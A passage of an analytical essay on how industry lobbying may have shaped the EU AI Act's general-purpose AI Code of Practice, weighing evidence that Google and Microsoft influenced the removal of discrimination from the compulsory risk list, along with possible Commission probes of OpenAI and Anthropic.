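*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean it had found an infringement, and it could close them without a fine.

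The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this puts both incidents outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources described a possible counterargument, that the incidents could reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. This is plausible if the company later sells the model, because it has to know the risks by then, but less convincing if the model is experimental and never released.

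Much may depend on which models were involved. One of the two OpenAI models was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the test, the company could hardly rely on an exemption for work done before release. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. OpenAI may have done so only as a precaution, but the notification makes it a little harder to argue that the Act was irrelevant to the incident.

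The dates are also a problem for the Commission, because both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to fine model providers. The duties had applied to new models for a year by then, but a court might not accept a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission could impose one. A fine would be easier to defend for a failure that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that a company knew was wrong and did not correct.

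## How can one tell whether industry feedback caused a change?

Both codes changed in developers' favour on many points between the first draft and the last, but that alone doesn't show that developers caused the changes. The drafters may have noticed a legal problem themselves, a government may have insisted, or participants with no stake in AI may have asked for the same changes. Political scientists call a match between what a group wanted and what it got "preference attainment". They distinguish it from influence because a group can get what it wanted by luck.

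| Test | What points to influence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The request reached the drafters before the change | The chairs collected comments before every new draft, so most changes pass this test |
| Wording | The new text repeats a company's unusual phrase | Both may have taken the phrase from the Act or an earlier draft |
| Allies | Only the companies wanted the change | Most submissions are unpublished |
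| Opponents | Others asked for the reverse, and the drafters sided with the companies | The companies may have had the better argument |
| Reasons | The drafters credit the feedback, or give a reason that does not fit the change | A sound public reason can coexist with private pressure |

In one case about data centres, matching wording was close to decisive evidence that industry feedback caused a change. In December 2023 the Commission circulated draft rules under which it would publish operators' energy and water data in aggregated form. Microsoft and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE then proposed an identical new article making the data for each individual data centre confidential. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the final rules of March 2024 contained the article almost word for word. The Commission replied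 that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That may be true of the general idea, but it does not explain why the final text so closely matches the industry's wording.

### Google, Microsoft and discrimination

The best-known case in the GPAI Code is the change that made discrimination an optional risk. The change came between the second draft of December 2024 and the third of March 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief by Torchio and Goodger (2025), places it in the second draft. This seems to be mistaken, because MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that signatories had to treat as systemic under that draft. The date matters because, if the second draft had already made the risk optional, the companies would have been asking for a change that had already been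 made.

Google and Microsoft commented on the second draft in confidential papers for member states. Both asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that they used identical wording and concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions down to small details.

That conclusion is very probably right. Both companies took the phrase in quotation marks from the draft, so it isn't evidence of coordination, but two lawyers working separately would be very unlikely to write the same full request around it. The overlap also seems to extend to copyright. The investigators quote the words "demonstrate proof of compliance" from the two companies' papers, and the same words appear in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, the unsigned paper in the German lobby register.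 Microsoft probably filed that paper, because the entry that lists it (Bundestag lobby register, 2025) is time-stamped to the same second that a version of Microsoft's own entry ended.

The companies could have coordinated without meeting. A trade association may have circulated a model answer, or one company may have passed its paper to the other. Either would be lawful and ordinary, and civil-society groups also send joint letters. But coordination affects how much weight the chairs should have given the papers, because the second paper would not be an independent opinion.

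Coordination also doesn't show whether the request worked. The match here is between two requests, rather than between a request and the law as in the data-centre case. The third draft did not keep the companies' phrase, and mentioned only a "risk to non-discrimination" as one example of a risk to fundamental rights.

### Applying the other tests

The timing is only loosely consistent with industry feedback having caused the changes. The chairs had already warned in the second draft that "significant updates will likely occur" before the third. They had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025, and Google's paper in the German register reached the finance ministry on the 17th. A request first made then might have been too late for the original schedule, although the draft was delayed by about three weeks. If the companies persuaded the chairs directly, they probably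 did so in written comments, which were due in mid-January, or at the chairs' workshop with developers, which was scheduled for late January.

Nobody outside the process can say how many of the 336 submissions on the second draft made the same request. Developers did not all agree on the list of risks, and Hugging Face criticised the choices made in the third draft.

Opponents had asked for the reverse. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the chairs to broaden the description of the risk. It objected to "large-scale" because the qualifier could make discrimination against small minorities a lower priority, and to "illegal" because nobody yet knew exactly how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The chairs had received conflicting requests, and the third draft moved in the direction the companies wanted.

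According to a note in the third draft from the European Commission, the chairs "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the risks they removed serious, but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data-protection and platform laws. In the same note, the chairs credited stakeholder feedback for a much smaller change, the return to the name "loss of control". So they were willing to mention feedback when it had persuaded them, but they gave a legal reason for removing these risks. They may still have got that legal argument from the companies.

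*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, probably also from Microsoft, later used the chairs' own two arguments, the capability test and the coverage by other rules, to argue for taking manipulation off the compulsory list. The chairs refused, so industry pressure was not enough by itself to get a risk removed. The capability test may explain why they treated manipulation differently from discrimination, since a more capable model is plausibly better at manipulating people, while weak models discriminate too. But the comparison is imperfect because, by the time the chairs decided on manipulation, members of the European Parliament had protested about the removal of discrimination, which made removing another risk politically harder.

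How much all this proves depends on how likely the change was without the companies. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the request mattered, and thinks that, if it did, the chairs had an 80% chance of making the change. If they had a 40% chance of making it anyway, the probability that the request mattered becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%.

If the change had only a 10% chance of happening otherwise, the result is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%. These figures are invented, but they show why rival explanations deserve more attention than the matching papers.

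### Could something else explain the change?

The chairs explain the change by saying that a code cannot go beyond the Act, which limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. This legal limit is the best alternative explanation to lobbying. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) dispute this reading of the Act, arguing that a systemic risk can also come from the large-scale adoption of a model. They add that developers are often the only ones able to monitor and clean their training data, a responsibility that the third draft did not acknowledge.

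Whichever reading is right, the Act had not changed since December, when the same chairs put discrimination on the compulsory list. The legal limit can explain why they removed it, but not why they did so in March. Perhaps they did not have time to examine the limit in the three weeks they had for the second draft. Or someone may have pointed it out to them, in which case the legal and lobbying explanations overlap.

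The chairs planned to meet representatives of member state governments in the week of 27 January, and Google and Microsoft were sending governments their papers at the time. The governments' comments to the chairs are not public. If a ministry repeated a company's argument, it was a channel for the company's influence. A ministry could also have reached the same view on its own, for instance to protect a national developer.

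Concern about Europe's competitiveness could have affected the third draft, which came out in March 2025. A month earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", a week after criticism from Meta and Google. The Commission had also decided to drop its proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had already argued for lighter regulation in his 2024 report on the EU economy, so the shift did not depend on American companies. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that at a workshop in late March someone defended lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI. Competitiveness could explain why the chairs wanted a shorter list, but not why they removed discrimination and kept manipulation.

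**The US government.** Vice-President JD Vance attacked EU regulation at the same summit. Later that month, President Trump called for tariffs on countries that hindered "American companies' global competitiveness", according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). Both came before the third draft.

The most direct pressure was a letter to the Commission from the US mission to the EU, which called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in applying the Act. Bloomberg reported the letter in late April, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Kroet that it had arrived. By then the third draft was six weeks old, so the letter can hardly have caused the removal of discrimination. It could have affected the final text, but on this point the final text became stricter again.

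Several of these causes probably contributed to the change. Companies argued for a reading of the Act that had some basis in its text, and the chairs accepted it when the Commission wanted a lighter code. Nothing public shows that the chairs would have kept discrimination on the list if Google and Microsoft had stayed silent. The minutes of the January workshop with developers would be the best evidence, especially if they record who first raised the definition of systemic risk.

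### The protest of July 2025

In the last weeks of drafting, outsiders could not compare the requests with the draft because they had not seen it. On 4 July 2025, authors' organisations and civil-rights groups wrote to Virkkunen after a Commission presentation indicated that the final code would no longer contain provisions on public transparency (European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025)).

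Within days, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament sent the Commission written questions about "the last-minute removal of key areas" and about weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks, Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. The group included Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. They asked how the Commission had safeguarded due process if Parliament had no say in such changes while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". Andrews quotes the question in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but does not quote a reply.

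The Commission does not seem to have answered it publicly since. Its spokesperson denied "structural favouring" in the spring, before the events in question. When the code came out on 10 July, Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders", which did not address who had seen the last version.

The word "reportedly" matters because the lawmakers were repeating what they had heard. Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar claim in an article ten days before the code appeared, and the two accounts may have the same source. If they are correct, providers had an opportunity to influence the text that others lacked, but this does not prove that any of them succeeded.

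Contrary to what critics had feared, the published code kept a limited duty to publish summaries of safety documents. Either the planned deletion was narrower than the presentation suggested, or somebody restored part of the text in the last few days, perhaps because of the protest. Industry did not get everything it wanted from the late changes. According to Andrews's summary of its press release, CCIA Europe complained that the provisions on opt-outs and copyright complaints had become worse.

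Benifei changed his tone after publication. He said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and providers had obtained "important concessions". He and McNamara acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure but thought the result was balanced, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

### What political scientists have found

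A single case is rarely enough to show whether feedback caused a change. Researchers often place each text on a scale from light to strict regulation. Suppose a draft stands at 8, a company wants 3, and the final text stands at 6. The text has moved two points towards the company's position. But if the drafters' own legal review would have moved it to 6.5 anyway, the company's feedback explains at most half a point. Researchers cannot observe where the text would have ended up without the feedback, so they look for patterns across many issues and groups.

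Heike Klüver published one of the largest such studies of the EU in 2013, covering 56 policy issues and 2,696 interest groups. She used software to estimate each group's position from the words in its consultation response, and combined these estimates with a survey of the groups. She found that a group's success depended mainly on the size of the whole coalition that wanted the same outcome, how much information that coalition supplied, and how much economic power and public support it had. If the same holds for the AI Act, the matching papers from Google and Microsoft would matter less than the number and strength of the other groups on their side.

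In 2015, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall published a study of 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and the positions of more than 1,000 companies, associations and citizen groups. Business was less successful than citizen groups, largely because it was often defending existing rules against a Commission and Parliament that both wanted change. It did better on issues that attracted little conflict.

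A code differs from those laws in ways that probably help business. Parliament does not vote on it, most of its clauses are too technical to attract public attention, and its success depends on companies signing it. American rule-making is in some respects a closer comparison, because officials publish a draft, collect comments and issue the final rule. In a 2006 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 US federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments on them. Final rules tended to move in the direction that business commenters wanted, but comments from others had no such effect. The pattern was stronger when business submitted a larger share of the comments.

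No academic study appears to have measured influence on the AI Act's codes in this way. The nearest equivalent is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. It compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals, including the amendments to the AI Act, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. The comparison is useful for finding matches, but it measures only preference attainment. Estimating influence would also require counting the requests that the Commission rejected and checking how often smaller companies and national governments wanted the same changes.

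Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. She found that the prevailing accounts of AI made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. She did not test whether the hearings changed any law. But if drafters already share the industry's view of what is feasible, they may never propose measures that companies would oppose, and comparing drafts will not reveal that influence.

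### Good rule-making or capture?

Regulators are supposed to listen to the companies they regulate. In 2014, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss defined capture as an industry using its own efforts to repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Under this definition, when a company gets a clause changed, it is not capture if the change also improves the rule.

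The argument that the GPAI Code was good rule-making rests on which changes the chairs made and which they refused. They dropped the early assessment of models still in training after an objection that anyone can check. They also kept outside testing and the manipulation risk despite determined opposition, and the final copyright chapter tightened some rules that the third draft had loosened. A drafter captured by industry would probably not have kept or tightened these rules. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the process transparent and inclusive, and says other regulators can learn from it.

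Those who suspect capture can point to the incentives. The Commission needed the largest developers to sign, and according to Nemitz and Oueslati, some in the EU had made those signatures "the currency of the Code's success". Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign, so its threat did not depend on the code's final requirements. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, but "enough to get them to sign". Civil-society groups had no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them.

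Nemitz and Oueslati add that companies often call a rule unfeasible and later comply without much trouble. Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", and now deals with hundreds of thousands of them a year. This pattern is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that a particular objection is false. Some objections to watermarking short texts, for example, are statistically sound.

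Secrecy makes it harder to tell the two explanations apart. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups noticed a clear loss of transparency from around the time of the third draft. They still consider the final code an acceptable compromise. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters had feared that the code would be meaningless and only legitimise what companies already did. The final safety chapter goes beyond what companies already did, since no leading developer's published framework covered all of it.

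The evidence suggests that the biggest developers had bargaining power unrelated to the quality of their arguments, but it does not support calling the whole code captured. A concession made only to obtain a signature is much harder to defend than one that fixes a mistake. The discrimination change falls between the two. The chairs published a legal argument for it, but they did not answer the opposing reading of the Act, and they later had to restore part of what they had removed.

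Chatham House wants the AI Office and the chairs to publish a report on how they designed the code, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies. For each major change, the report could state who asked for it, who objected and which argument persuaded the chairs. US agencies already have to respond to significant comments when they issue a final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they ignore one.
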